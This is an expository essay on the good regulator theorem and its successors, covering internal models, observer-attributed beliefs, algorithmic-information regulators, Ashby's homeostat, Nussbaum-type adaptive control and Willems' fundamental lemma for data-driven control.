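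Bayesian reasoning normally revises beliefs in response to evidence, but these beliefs change without any. The interpretation achieves consistency by treating the environment as less predictable than it is. State 1 leads to state 2, but the interpretation allows either 2 or 5. Learning that the environment was in state 1 and not in state 4 would therefore not change the next belief. The beliefs are also lists of possibilities without probabilities, and no two lists overlap. Baltieri and colleagues accept that this is a very simple form of Bayesian reasoning. Their result connects two meanings of "model", but it doesn't show that an integrator weighs evidence.

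Two of the result's conditions limit what it implies for black boxes. The first is full observability, which here means that the controller can see the complete state of the system, though not that of the environment. An observer of a sealed box usually sees much less. The second is that the controller stops responding to the system once regulation has succeeded. Noise can make this impossible. For example, a thermostat that switches at 19°C and 21°C to keep a room between 18°C and 22°C has to keep responding to the temperature even while the room is within that range.

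### How the principle differs from the theorem of 1970

The internal model principle is historically related to the earlier good regulator theorem, but neither is a special case of the other, although the principle is often described as the theorem restricted to differential equations. Sontag traces the principle to biological cybernetics, and Thobani describes it as a more rigorous version of the theorem.

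| | Theorem of 1970 | Internal model principle |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator models | the state of the system | the source of the disturbance |
| What counts as a model | an action that is a function of the state | a part that can generate the same signals |
| Standard of success | lowest possible entropy of outcomes | no error in the long run, despite small changes in the system |
| What the regulator can respond to | the exact state | the error |

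The proportional controller is a model of the room by the 1970 definition, because its action, –9*x*, is a function of the room's state, but it has no internal model of the disturbance. The integral controller has an internal model of the disturbance but is not a model of the room by the 1970 definition, because its action is not a function of *x*. When *x* is zero, it supplies no cooling if the oven has only just come on, and one unit if the oven has been on for a long time.

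The standards of success also differ. Suppose the oven heats the room on half of all days (*d* = 1) and an open window cools it on the other half (*d* = –1). Without control, the final error is 1 or –1. With proportional control, it is 0.1 or –0.1. The error has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases, so by Conant and Ashby's measure the proportional controller achieves nothing, even though it reduces the size of the error by 90%.

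Thobani's narrower point is correct. In Wonham's version, the controller's state is a function of the source's state, so the controller meets the 1970 definition of a model if we put the source in place of the system. If we instead counted the oven as part of the system, the 1970 proof would show only that some best controller acts as a function of the room and the oven together. A controller that measures the oven directly would satisfy that conclusion without an integrator. The internal model principle also requires that success survive small changes, a requirement absent from the 1970 theorem. Conversely, a result about eliminating errors over time doesn't establish anything about minimising entropy in an arbitrary table of outcomes.

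Wonham illustrates the principle with a story from Mark Twain, who trained as a pilot on the Mississippi. Twain's teacher told him to learn the river well enough to "steer by the shape that's in your head". In control terms, the river's course is the signal the pilot has to follow, and the boat is the system. The pilot's model is of the river, and he can know every bend without being able to explain how the engine works.

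The pilot still needs to know which way the boat turns when the wheel moves, and about how quickly. The integral controller must likewise be set up to match the direction and approximate speed of the system's response. If somebody connects the cooler the wrong way round, the controller's corrections make the error grow without limit. If the sensor and cooler are slow, a controller that adds up errors too fast produces growing oscillations.

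If a sealed system is close to linear, a few tests may reveal the direction and approximate speed of its response. Predicting the kinds of disturbance it will face from past observations is harder. An integrator might cancel constant disturbances perfectly for ten years, then make the effect of the first oscillating disturbance worse than it would have been without control.

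## Brains, simple robots and the meaning of having a model

An integral controller needs little more than a copy of the source of a disturbance, but Conant and Ashby made a much larger claim about the brain. Others had suggested that the brain might work by building models of its environment, and Conant and Ashby thought their theorem proved that it does. According to their abstract, a living brain must learn by forming one or more models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival.

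Conant and Ashby hoped the theorem would give neurology a theoretical basis, and they compared the brain with the heart. Two centuries earlier, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was right. Engineers now know what a pump ought to do, so they can measure how efficiently a heart does it. Conant and Ashby wanted a similar standard for the brain.

### The argument about the brain, step by step

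The 1970 paper moves quickly from the theorem to the brain. Written out, the argument seems to need these steps:

1. The brain is a regulator, and its task is its owner's survival.
2. It is as successful as a regulator can be, and no more complex than it has to be.
3. The actions of such a regulator are a function of the states of the system it regulates.
4. A regulator whose actions are such a function is a model of that system.
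5. The system that the brain regulates is its environment.
6. So the brain must model its environment, and it must learn by forming that model.

Step 3 is the theorem, which holds if the brain can respond to the system's exact state. Step 4 is a definition. Most of the problems are in the other steps.

Step 1 is reasonable in ordinary language, but the theorem measures success by the entropy of outcomes. A stopped heart has a constant rate, so survival and low entropy are different goals. Step 2 is false of any real brain. Conant and Ashby allowed for this with the words "so far as", but their theorem doesn't cover nearly optimal regulators. Real brains also have to rely on their senses, which don't reveal the exact state of anything.

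Step 5 is ambiguous. To stay alive, an animal has to keep its blood temperature, water and sugar within limits, and these are states of its body. If we count the body as part of the brain's environment, a brain that responded only to blood temperature could satisfy the conclusion with no information about the world outside the body.

The reference to learning in step 6 doesn't follow, because nothing in the proof concerns how a regulator acquires its policy. For example, a chick that freezes from birth whenever a shadow passes overhead has a function from states to actions without having learned it.

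The theorem shows only that an ideal brain with perfect information could always take the same action in the same state, which gives an experimenter nothing to look for. The comparison with the heart is better than the argument it accompanies, because Ashby's law of 1956 does supply a standard for measuring a brain. If an animal must respond differently to each of 1,000 equally likely situations, its nervous system has to carry about 10 bits of information about the situation to its muscles.

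### Machines that do without an obvious model

A well-known counterexample, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave in 1995, is the governor that James Watt used on steam engines. An engine speeds up or slows down as its load and steam pressure change. The engine turns the governor's spindle, which carries two hinged arms with heavy balls at the ends. When the engine runs faster, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

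Van Gelder compared this with a governor that a programmer might design, which would measure the speed, compare it with a target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps. The arms and the engine influence each other continuously, and van Gelder argued that "representation" was too simple a word for this relationship. Another philosopher, William Bechtel, replied that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because the valve has to respond to the speed and the arms carry that information to it.

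Bechtel's reply seems right, but it gives little support to anyone who expects a regulator to contain a model of its system. The arms carry information about the engine's recent speed, but no prediction and no separate record of the load or the steam pressure. The governor also regulates imperfectly, like the proportional controller in the heated room. Under a heavier load, the engine settles at a slightly lower speed.

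Valentino Braitenberg, a neuroscientist, described even simpler machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, with each sensor wired to the motor on the opposite side. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light and drives the right motor faster, so the vehicle turns left, toward the lamp. If the wires run straight back instead of crossing, the vehicle turns away. Onlookers who don't know the wiring may call the first vehicle aggressive and the second timid.

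The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots on a similar principle in the 1980s. He gave them layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and no central map. He advised using the world as its own model. One robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, whether the arm had found a can or a person had handed it one. Randall Beer evolved small neural networks in simulation to control an agent that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent told them apart by moving back and forth beneath them. Beer attributed its success to the interaction of network, body and environment rather than to a description of the object stored in the network.

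None of these machines contradicts what Conant and Ashby proved. Braitenberg's vehicle counts as a model by their definition if the system's state is the light reaching its sensors, because its motor speeds are a function of that light. The others are not known to be optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But they are evidence against the popular interpretation of the theorem, that anything that regulates well must contain a map or a simulation.

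Simple robots don't show that brains lack maps. Braitenberg's vehicle relies on the light getting brighter towards the lamp, and it will keep pushing against a sheet of glass that blocks its way. People and many animals can go round an obstacle and use what they know for new goals. Richens and colleagues' results on agents with many goals therefore give a better reason to expect models in brains than the 1970 theorem does.

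### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci wanted a theorem that would also cover these machines. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, they distinguish *being* a model from *having* one. In the 1970 paper, a regulator is a model if its actions match the system's states in a certain way. In their theorem, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment.

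Their setting is a loop of two machines, an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action that depends on its internal state. The environment then changes and produces a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer chooses a *good set*, which contains every acceptable combination of agent state and environment state. The good set can restrict the environment (such as the room around a thermostat), the agent (such as an animal's body temperature), or both.

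Some good combinations lead to bad ones later. So the agent counts as a good regulator if there is a *regulating set*, a non-empty collection of good combinations that the pair of machines never leaves once inside.

For example, suppose a room warms by 1°C at each step while the heating is on and cools by 1°C while it is off. The thermostat's sensor has only three readings: "low" at 19°C or below, "high" at 21°C or above, and "middle" in between. The thermostat turns the heating on at "low", turns it off at "high", and does not change it at "middle". The good set is any temperature from 19°C to 21°C, with the heating on or off.

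| Heating and temperature now | Next temperature | Sensor reading | Heating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, 19°C | 20°C | middle | on |
| on, 20°C | 21°C | high | off |
| off, 21°C | 20°C | middle | off |
| off, 20°C | 19°C | low | on |

These four combinations lead only to one another, so they form a regulating set. The good set contains two more combinations. If the heating is on at 21°C, the room overshoots to 22°C, and if it is off at 19°C, the room falls to 18°C.

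Virgo and colleagues obtain the agent's beliefs directly from the regulating set. If R is that set, *x* is a state of the agent and *y* a state of the environment, then the belief in state *x* is

ψ(*x*) = all the states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in R.

So when the heating is on, we can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19°C or 20°C. When the heating is off, the believed temperature is 20°C or 21°C.

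These beliefs have to change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and knows the heating is on, expects 20°C or 21°C next. A reading of "high" leaves only 21°C. The thermostat then switches off, and its new belief is 20°C or 21°C, which includes 21°C. The new belief can be vaguer than the evidence allows, because Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget things, but it must not exclude anything that is still possible. A map from internal states to beliefs that always obeys this rule is a *consistent belief map*.

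Their main theorem is that an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if the corresponding interpretation meets three conditions:

- The beliefs update consistently.
- In at least one of its states, the agent believes that something is possible.
- Whatever the agent believes possible is also acceptable.

The proof matches each of these conditions to part of the definition of a regulating set. The pair of machines never leaves R exactly when the agent's next belief includes every possible next state of the environment. R is non-empty exactly when some belief is non-empty. R lies inside the good set exactly when everything the agent believes possible is acceptable.

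This theorem needs neither optimality nor entropy. The agent doesn't have to see the whole state of what it regulates, which Baltieri and colleagues had required in their work on the internal model principle. The theorem does assume machines that move in discrete steps without randomness, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to random systems. Because the good set can concern the agent's own body, they draw an informal corollary that every good regulator of itself has a model of its environment. This is close to what Conant and Ashby wanted to show about the brain.

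The beliefs may also be false. An observer can interpret a thermostat wired to a cooling unit as believing that it controls a heater, even though the thermostat will get readings that this belief rules out.

### The doorstop and the detective

The theorem covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the theorem's interpretation can give it only one belief, which never changes: that the world is in one of the states in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. They put a detective at the other extreme, and many simple robots somewhere in between. A detective searches for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's beliefs change with the evidence, and the theorem's interpretation should reflect what the detective really knows.

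This preserves the word "every", but it makes the claim much less informative. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the belief map is "really just" the regulating set in another form. So someone who knows that a device regulates its surroundings learns nothing more about it from being told that it has a model. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model.

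They leave largely open the useful question of how to tell a trivial model from a serious one. A trivial model can still have beliefs that change. Suppose the doorstop is made of absorbent wood and gets wet when it rains. An observer can choose a regulating set in which a wet doorstop always goes with rain, and then interpret the doorstop as believing correctly that it is raining. This belief follows the weather but has nothing to do with holding the door.

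One remedy is to change the internal state directly and see whether regulation fails. The door stays open if someone dries the doorstop during a storm, but if someone switches the thermostat off at 19°C, the room falls to 18°C and leaves the good set. So regulation depends on the thermostat's state but not on the doorstop's dampness. This test isn't part of the theorem, which doesn't consider such interventions.

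Even under this remedy, some surprising systems count as having beliefs. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* proposes Daisyworld, James Lovelock's simulated planet, as a candidate good regulator. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, while white ones reflect it and cool the planet. As the sun grows brighter, white daisies replace black ones and the temperature stays fairly steady. An observer could interpret the share of white daisies as a belief about the sun's brightness, and repainting the daisies would upset the climate. Saying that the daisies "have a model" is mostly a choice of words, because everyone can agree about how the planet works.

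Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. They argue that the interpretation is still not arbitrary, because the patterns that make it possible are real features of the system. This defence is fair, but an observer must understand a lot about an agent and its environment before finding a regulating set, so the theorem does not offer an easier way to understand a black box.

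It is easy to cite the result without mentioning that the model is an observer's interpretation of the system. Zhuravlev (2026), in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, applies the theorem to a speculative physics in which the universe is a network that changes by simple rules. Zhuravlev correctly concludes in the paper's proposition that persistent observers in this network "can be interpreted as" having internal models, but claims in the abstract that the theorem requires them to maintain such models. The section after the proposition builds a theory of learning on that stronger claim. The theorem wasn't needed, because Zhuravlev had already defined these observers as things that use an internal model to predict their surroundings.

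### Models as shared information

Giulio Ruffini looked for a definition that depends less on an observer. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the world W and the regulator R are both computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. The world also outputs a string of zeros and ones. The complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

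Ruffini compares the world's output when the regulator is on with its output when the regulator is off and sends only zeros. The *gap*, Δ, is the complexity of the second output minus that of the first. A good regulator has a positive gap, because it makes the output simpler. The regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information,

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) – K(W, R),

where K(W, R) is the length of the shortest description of both together. If one program helps to describe the other, M is positive.

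The aim is to infer a large M from a large gap. Ruffini starts with a standard way of weighing explanations, in which a program of *n* bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves it. For any pair of world and regulator that would explain the observed output, the theorem is

P(W, R | output) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) – Δ),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the pair. The proof is short. A pair that takes many bits to describe is an unlikely explanation of a simple output. The world alone must take about as many bits as its output with the regulator off, since running the world produces that output. So if the gap is large, the pair has a long description, unless the two programs share information.

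This bound is correct. Ruffini then draws from it the stronger conclusion that the probability of M falling short of the gap by *k* bits or more is at most about 2⁻ᵏ. With a gap of 1,000 bits, the regulator would almost certainly share nearly 1,000 bits with the world.

### From one pair to all likely pairs

The stronger conclusion doesn't follow, because a bound on the probability of each pair is not a bound on their total probability. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket has one chance in a million, but one of them still wins. The total probability of pairs that share little information is the sum of their individual probabilities, and there may be an enormous number of such pairs.

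A simple counterexample shows that the conclusion is false. Suppose the world contains a list of 1,000 random bits. At each step it prints the next bit if the regulator sends 0, and prints 0 if the regulator sends 1. When the regulator is off, it sends only zeros, so the world prints all its random bits. A regulator that always sends 1 makes the world print only zeros, so the gap is about 1,000 bits. But the program "always send 1" is only a few bits long, so it can share at most a few bits of information with the world.

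Each such pair is an extremely unlikely explanation, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, nearly all of them incompressible, and each list gives a different world whose output the same regulator would hold at zero. Suppose that everything in the two programs except the list takes 50 bits. Each pair then has a prior weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰, and together the pairs have about 2⁻⁵⁰. Learning that the output was all zeros can only raise this share, because every one of these pairs predicts it. If the list had a million bits, the total would still be about 2⁻⁵⁰. Ruffini's conclusion implies that it would be roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so no choice of constant can make the conclusion true.

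The paper's appendix contains the same mistake in a more general form. There are at most about 2^(*b* – K(*x*)) programs of length *b* that print a string *x*, and each has a weight of 2^(–*b*). Their total probability is therefore at most about 2^(–K(*x*)), a bound that doesn't depend on *b*. The appendix nevertheless concludes that the total probability halves with each extra bit of length.

Ruffini came close to the counterexample. In the appendix, Ruffini describes a world that goes silent when the regulator starts by sending a run of zeros, and uses it to show that a simple output doesn't prove shared information. But a regulator that is off also sends zeros, so that world is silent whether the regulator is on or off, and there is no gap. There would be a gap if a run of ones silenced the world instead.

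The inference works much better in another case from the appendix. Suppose the world compares its random bits with the regulator's signal and outputs 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. To keep the output at zero, the regulator has to send the same 1,000 bits as the world's list. Ruffini shows that a regulator that sends random bits has at most about one chance in 2^(Δ – 1) of making the output Δ bits simpler. Noise-cancelling headphones have a similar task, since they must produce a wave that matches the noise. The regulator's task in the earlier world is more like muting a radio, which works whatever the station is playing.

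The headphones counter each sound as it arrives, while the mute button blocks all sound. The gap alone isn't enough to tell which kind of world the regulator is in.

Ruffini published a revised version of *The Algorithmic Regulator* in the journal *Entropy* in February 2026. It keeps the step from single pairs to all likely pairs, and adds the claim that a regulator producing a substantial gap "must carry" information about the world. In the appendices, Ruffini still accepts that the on and off outputs cannot prove this by themselves, and gives that as the reason for the argument from probability, which is the part that fails.

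The revision also proposes a way to find agents in simulated worlds or living tissue. A researcher would try different boundaries between "agent" and "environment" and choose the ones with the largest gap, using ordinary file compression to estimate complexity. This could be useful for finding parts that make their surroundings more orderly, but it is a poor test for agents with models of the world, because a mute button has no such model and would still score very well.

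Ruffini adds that a regulator behaves as if its objective were to make the output as simple as possible. But the theorem behind this claim only compares the complexities of two outputs, and it would hold for any two strings. A regulator that removes 1 bit when it could have removed 1,000 also has a positive gap, even though it does not behave as if it were minimising complexity.

### The free energy principle

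These questions matter to neuroscience because some influential theories of the brain appeal to the good regulator theorem. Ruffini writes that it underpins Karl Friston's free energy principle. A reader of Wentworth's post *fixing the good regulator theorem* suggests that the theorem may have spread so widely partly because people saw a confident title and a high citation count, and assumed that somebody else had checked the proof.

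According to the free energy principle, living things stay alive by acting as if they were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. For a sensation *s* and a belief *q* about its causes,

free energy = –log *p*(*s*) + the distance between *q* and the correct posterior.

Here *p* is a *generative model*, which assigns probabilities to causes and to the sensations they produce. The first term is large when the sensation is surprising. The "distance" is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when the belief is exactly right.

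The sealed machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and its lamp is right 80% of the time. A red light has a probability of one half, so its surprise is 1 bit. An operator who sees it and believes a fault is 80% likely has a free energy of 1 bit, the minimum for that light, while one who stays at 50% has a free energy of 1.32 bits. An agent can lower its free energy by correcting its beliefs, or by acting to make surprising sensations rarer.

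The formula requires *p*, so the theory needs a reason to think that a brain has a generative model. The 1970 theorem can't provide that reason, because a model in that theorem is only a list of actions, without any probabilities.

The free energy principle has mathematical arguments of its own, so this doesn't refute it. Some versions of the principle rely on a "synchronisation map" that links an organism's internal states to its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues think this map resembles their belief map, and their theorem came partly from trying to remove the approximations and technical assumptions from one of Friston's arguments. They don't know whether the two results are precisely related.

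If they are, the result would support only a modest version of the principle. We could choose a good set that contains every state in which an organism still exists. Any organism sure to stay in that set would then have a model of its environment, in Virgo and colleagues' sense, but so would a pebble on a quiet beach. To show that a brain does more than the pebble, a neuroscientist needs evidence about how the brain's internal states change with what it senses and what happens when somebody disturbs those states.

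### Arguments about consciousness

Ruffini's interest in regulators comes from a theory of consciousness in which an *algorithmic agent* keeps itself going by running compact models of its world, together with an objective and a planner. *Structured Dynamics in The Algorithmic Agent* (Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek, 2025) describes such models as capturing the regularities that structure subjective experience. The regulator paper is meant to show when a cell, an animal or a machine is such an agent.

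A large gap doesn't establish that a regulator has a substantial model, and the other two ingredients are too easy to meet. Ruffini acknowledges that every deterministic regulator has a policy, which is all that "planner" means here. Even a regulator that shared a great deal of information with its world would only satisfy the theory's description of an agent. The theory needs a further premise to conclude that such an agent has experiences, and theorems about regulation neither support nor refute that premise.

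These theorems also give little support to critics of computational theories of mind. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto argue that a computational description of a physical system depends on someone's choice of boundaries, states and interpretation. They conclude that consciousness, which they take to be intrinsic, can't consist in computation and must depend on physical organisation of the kind found in metabolism. The models in Virgo and colleagues' theorem depend on an observer in the same way, which may make the theorem look like stronger support for this argument than it is.

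The theorem guarantees that an observer can find at least one interpretation that attributes beliefs to a doorstop. This shows only that such an attribution is no evidence of a mind. It doesn't rule out that a brain also has models in some stronger sense, which neuroscientists could locate and alter. It also leaves open whether consciousness would depend on those models.

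## Controlling a system without identifying it

There are at least four ways to regulate a system without fully identifying it: trial and error, controllers that adjust themselves, control computed directly from recorded data, and limits on what the system can affect. Each method still needs something that may be missing, whether a bounded class of possible systems, a trustworthy feedback signal, errors small enough to survive while the regulator learns, or a secure boundary around the system.

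### Trial and error in the homeostat

Ashby's homeostat, which he tested in 1948, regulates by trial and error. As Ashby explained in *Design for a Brain* (1952), it has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit produces a current roughly proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre. This current flows to the other three units and turns their magnets. On the way it passes through one component that sets its direction and another that sets its strength. With some settings of these components, the magnets return to the centre after a push, but with others each movement reinforces the rest and the magnets swing further and further out.

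A stepping switch with 25 positions selects each unit's settings, so the four switches together offer 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so nobody had designed them to work. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and that unit's switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back.

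Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. It changes its setting whenever its variables reach their limits, and keeps the first setting that prevents this. In one test, the operator connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection. The magnet swung to its limit, the switch moved once, and the new position happened to be stable. After a second reversal, the switch went through three unstable positions before reaching a stable fourth.

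The homeostat never identifies what has gone wrong. It would search in the same way if another unit had changed, or if a hidden clock had altered the system after a million steps. No finite test can rule out such a clock in a completely unknown machine, but an ultrastable device can respond to the resulting change by searching again.

### What trial and error requires

This only helps if the device can detect the failure and survive it. Ashby listed several ways the homeostat could fail, and pointed out that animals fail in the same ways. If the limits are in the wrong place, the device may not react until it is too late. He compared this with a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother sometimes smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. The girl was able to move away, but she lacked the signal that would have made her do it.

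Sudden dangers are another problem. Ashby imagined connecting the homeostat to a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away from the centre if they passed through a certain state. The machine would do nothing to avoid that state, because nothing would go wrong until it got there. A device can also abandon a good setting before it has had time to work if it changes settings too quickly, or let a bad one do serious damage if it changes them too slowly.

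Even if every failure is harmless, the search may take too long. Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and the device takes a second on average to find a setting that works in one environment. Finding a setting that works in three environments takes about 100 seconds. For twenty, Ashby calculated 3.2 billion centuries.

He made a similar calculation for a system with 1,000 variables, each of which has an even chance of becoming stable in any second. The time the system takes to become stable depends on how the variables are connected.

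| How the variables become stable | Average time |
|---|---|
| all in the same second | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| one after another, each keeping its success | about 33 minutes |
| all independently, each keeping its success | about 11 seconds |

(Ashby printed about 8 minutes and half a second for the last two cases. These figures don't follow from his assumptions, but correcting them hardly affects the contrast.)

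Living things do have parts that learn separately. Ashby quoted an experiment in which a biologist fed one side of a sea anemone's mouth alternately with meat and with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, that side rejected the paper, while the other side still accepted it and had to learn for itself. But many tasks can't be divided into parts that are learned separately. A learner driver who can barely keep a car straight may steer towards the pavement when changing gear.

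Trial and error can replace knowledge of how each part works, but in a large system this requires parts that can adapt separately. An observer outside a black box may not know whether the system has such parts. If the parts have to succeed all at once, more trials will not solve the problem.

Model-free reinforcement learning is a modern relative of this method. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that it generally needs a lot of data but little prior knowledge beyond a reward and a definition of the states and actions. Their table of methods lists its stability and safety guarantees as "none intrinsic".

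### A controller that doesn't know which way to push

Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings by a rule rather than at random. For a long time, engineers assumed that to design such a controller they had to know the sign of the system's response, meaning whether a positive input pushes the output up or down.

The mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983) that the sign is not necessary. Suppose an error *x* changes at the rate

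*x*′ = *ax* + *qu*,

where *u* is the controller's action and nobody knows *a* or *q*, except that *q* isn't zero. If *a* is positive, the error grows when left alone. A controller of Nussbaum's type stores one number, *k*, and follows the rules

*k*′ = *x*² and *u* = *k*² cos(*k*) *x*.

As long as there is an error, *k* increases, and the factor *k*² cos(*k*) swings between positive and negative values, with each swing larger than the last. The controller therefore pushes in one direction, then harder in the other, and so on until the error disappears.

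To see why this works, we can calculate *x*² as a function of *k*. If *k* starts at zero and *x* starts at *x*₀, then

*x*² = *x*₀² + 2*ak* + 2*q*(*k*² sin *k* + 2*k* cos *k* – 2 sin *k*).

For large *k*, the term containing *k*² sin *k* outweighs the others, and it keeps changing sign whether *q* is positive or negative. If *k* grew without limit, the right-hand side would eventually become negative. But a square can't be negative, so *k* must level off, which can happen only if the error goes to zero.

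For example, suppose *a* = 1 and the error starts at 1. If *q* = 1, the error peaks at about 2.3 and *k* settles at 2.8. If *q* = –1, the controller spends longer pushing the wrong way, so the error peaks at about 7.1 and *k* settles at 6.1. In both cases the controller succeeds without identifying the system, since many different pairs of *a* and *q* could have led to the same final value of *k*.

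### Mårtensson's theorem

Nussbaum's result concerned systems with a single state variable. Mårtensson (1985), in *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, extended the idea to linear systems of any finite size. The designer needs to know only the *order* of some fixed linear controller that would stabilise the system, which is how many numbers that controller stores. A proportional controller stores none, so its order is 0, and an integral controller that stores one running total has order 1. The designer doesn't need to know which controller of that order would work, or how large the system is.

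The proof describes a search that cannot fail:

1. All linear controllers of a given order correspond to points in a space, with one coordinate for each adjustable setting.
2. If one point stabilises the system, so do all points close enough to it, because a tiny change in the settings can't make a stable system unstable.
3. The adaptive controller moves along a curve that comes arbitrarily close to every point in the space, so it passes through this stabilising region again and again.
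4. The accumulated size of the system's inputs and outputs drives the movement along the curve. The curve's design makes this movement less and less sensitive to that total, so the controller eventually stays in a stabilising region long enough for the signals to die away. The movement then stops.

If the designer doesn't know the order either, the controller can also search through the orders, returning to each repeatedly. Mårtensson omitted the details of this last proof but said checking it was straightforward.

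Mårtensson's theorem contradicts the claim that controlling an unknown linear system requires identifying it. But he called the controller "absolutely useless for every practical purpose" and valued it only as a proof that such control is possible.

Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a controller of Mårtensson's type on the system with *a* = 1 and *q* = –1. The error started at 1 and reached 300,000 before the controller brought it down. Brogliato (1992) likewise described the temporary behaviour of controllers based on Nussbaum's method as "quite violent". The theorems guarantee that the error eventually goes to zero, but a real machine would usually break before that happened.

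Measurement noise is also a problem for Nussbaum's controller. Because *k* increases whenever the measured error isn't zero, a noisy sensor keeps it increasing after the real error has gone. *k* then moves past a value that worked, and the controller starts pushing the wrong way. Fu and Barmish found that a small, steady oscillation in the measurements could cause this, and warned that any persistent noise might, however small.

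### What a bounded class adds

Fu and Barmish avoided the enormous overshoot by assuming more about the system, namely an upper limit on its order and known bounds on its parameters. As in Moore's theorem about machines with a known number of states, these limits make a finite search possible. For each system in the class, at least one controller on a finite list will stabilise it. The regulator tries each controller in turn and moves on if the output doesn't shrink fast enough.

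Suppose the designer knows that *a* is between 0 and 2, and that *q* is between 0.5 and 2 in size but may have either sign. Two controllers are then enough, *u* = 6*x* and *u* = –6*x*. The right one always makes the error shrink, and the wrong one always makes it grow. If the regulator can measure the error exactly and tests the wrong one for a tenth of a unit of time, the error grows by a factor of about four at most. The designer still doesn't know the exact values of *a* and *q*, but knowing these bounds keeps the overshoot small when it could otherwise be huge.

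The bounds have to be right, however. Fu and Barmish acknowledged that their class excludes systems with extra parts that react arbitrarily fast, which engineers often leave out of their models. The omission matters because Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues had just studied how such parts affect existing adaptive controllers, in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), and found two places where the adaptive loop could amplify a signal without limit.

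### Using the record itself

The third method requires no search. An experimenter records how the system responds to a varied input, then uses the record to predict how it would respond to other inputs. *A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) contains the result that makes this possible, which control engineers now call Willems' fundamental lemma.

In a linear system, adding two possible histories gives another possible history, and so does multiplying a history by a number. Suppose each unit of heat added to a tank raises the next minute's temperature by one degree, and the tank loses half its excess over room temperature every minute. An observer knows only that the tank is linear and that one number describes its state. The observer makes this record.

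| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat added | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Degrees above room temperature | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The tank is now 6° above room temperature, and the observer wants to predict what two units of heat will do over the next minute. Between minutes 2 and 3, one unit of heat took the tank from 1° to 1.5°. Doubling these figures gives two units of heat and a rise from 2° to 3°. Between minutes 0 and 1, the tank went from 4° to 2° without heat. Adding the two histories gives two units of heat and a drop from 6° to 5°. The prediction is correct because the tank keeps half of its 6° and gains 2° from the heat. The observer made this prediction without calculating how fast the tank cools.

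Willems and colleagues proved that one record can supply every possible history of a given length in this way. The system must be linear, its rules must not change over time, and it must be controllable, which means that suitable inputs can steer it from any past behaviour to any future behaviour it is capable of. The input must also vary enough that no fixed linear relation holds throughout the record among *n* + *L* successive input values, where *n* is the system's order (the number of variables in its state) and *L* is the length of the histories. A constant input fails this test because each value equals the one before.

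### How long the record must be

For a system with one input and order 2, and histories of 10 steps, the input has to pass this test for runs of 12 values. Ruling out every linear relation among 12 values takes at least 12 overlapping runs. A record of *T* samples contains *T* – 11 such runs, so it needs at least 23 samples. With *m* inputs, the general minimum is

(*n* + *L*)(*m* + 1) – 1.

Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) proved in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* that this much variety is also necessary for one input to work for every controllable system. A particular system may need fewer samples. In this example, 21 could supply all the histories if the input happened to suit the system, but an experimenter who didn't know the system couldn't be confident of choosing such an input.

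A controller that plans 10 steps ahead needs slightly more data because its plan also has to fit the last few measurements, which show the system's current state. With two past samples, each history has 12 steps and the minimum record rises to 27 samples. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated car that had to reach a target on flat ground, using only measurements of its position. Their controller planned 20 steps ahead and used 4 past samples, so it needed a record of at least 51 samples. From that length on, the car behaved exactly as it did under a controller with a perfect model. With a much shorter record, the controller couldn't find any plan that fitted the data.

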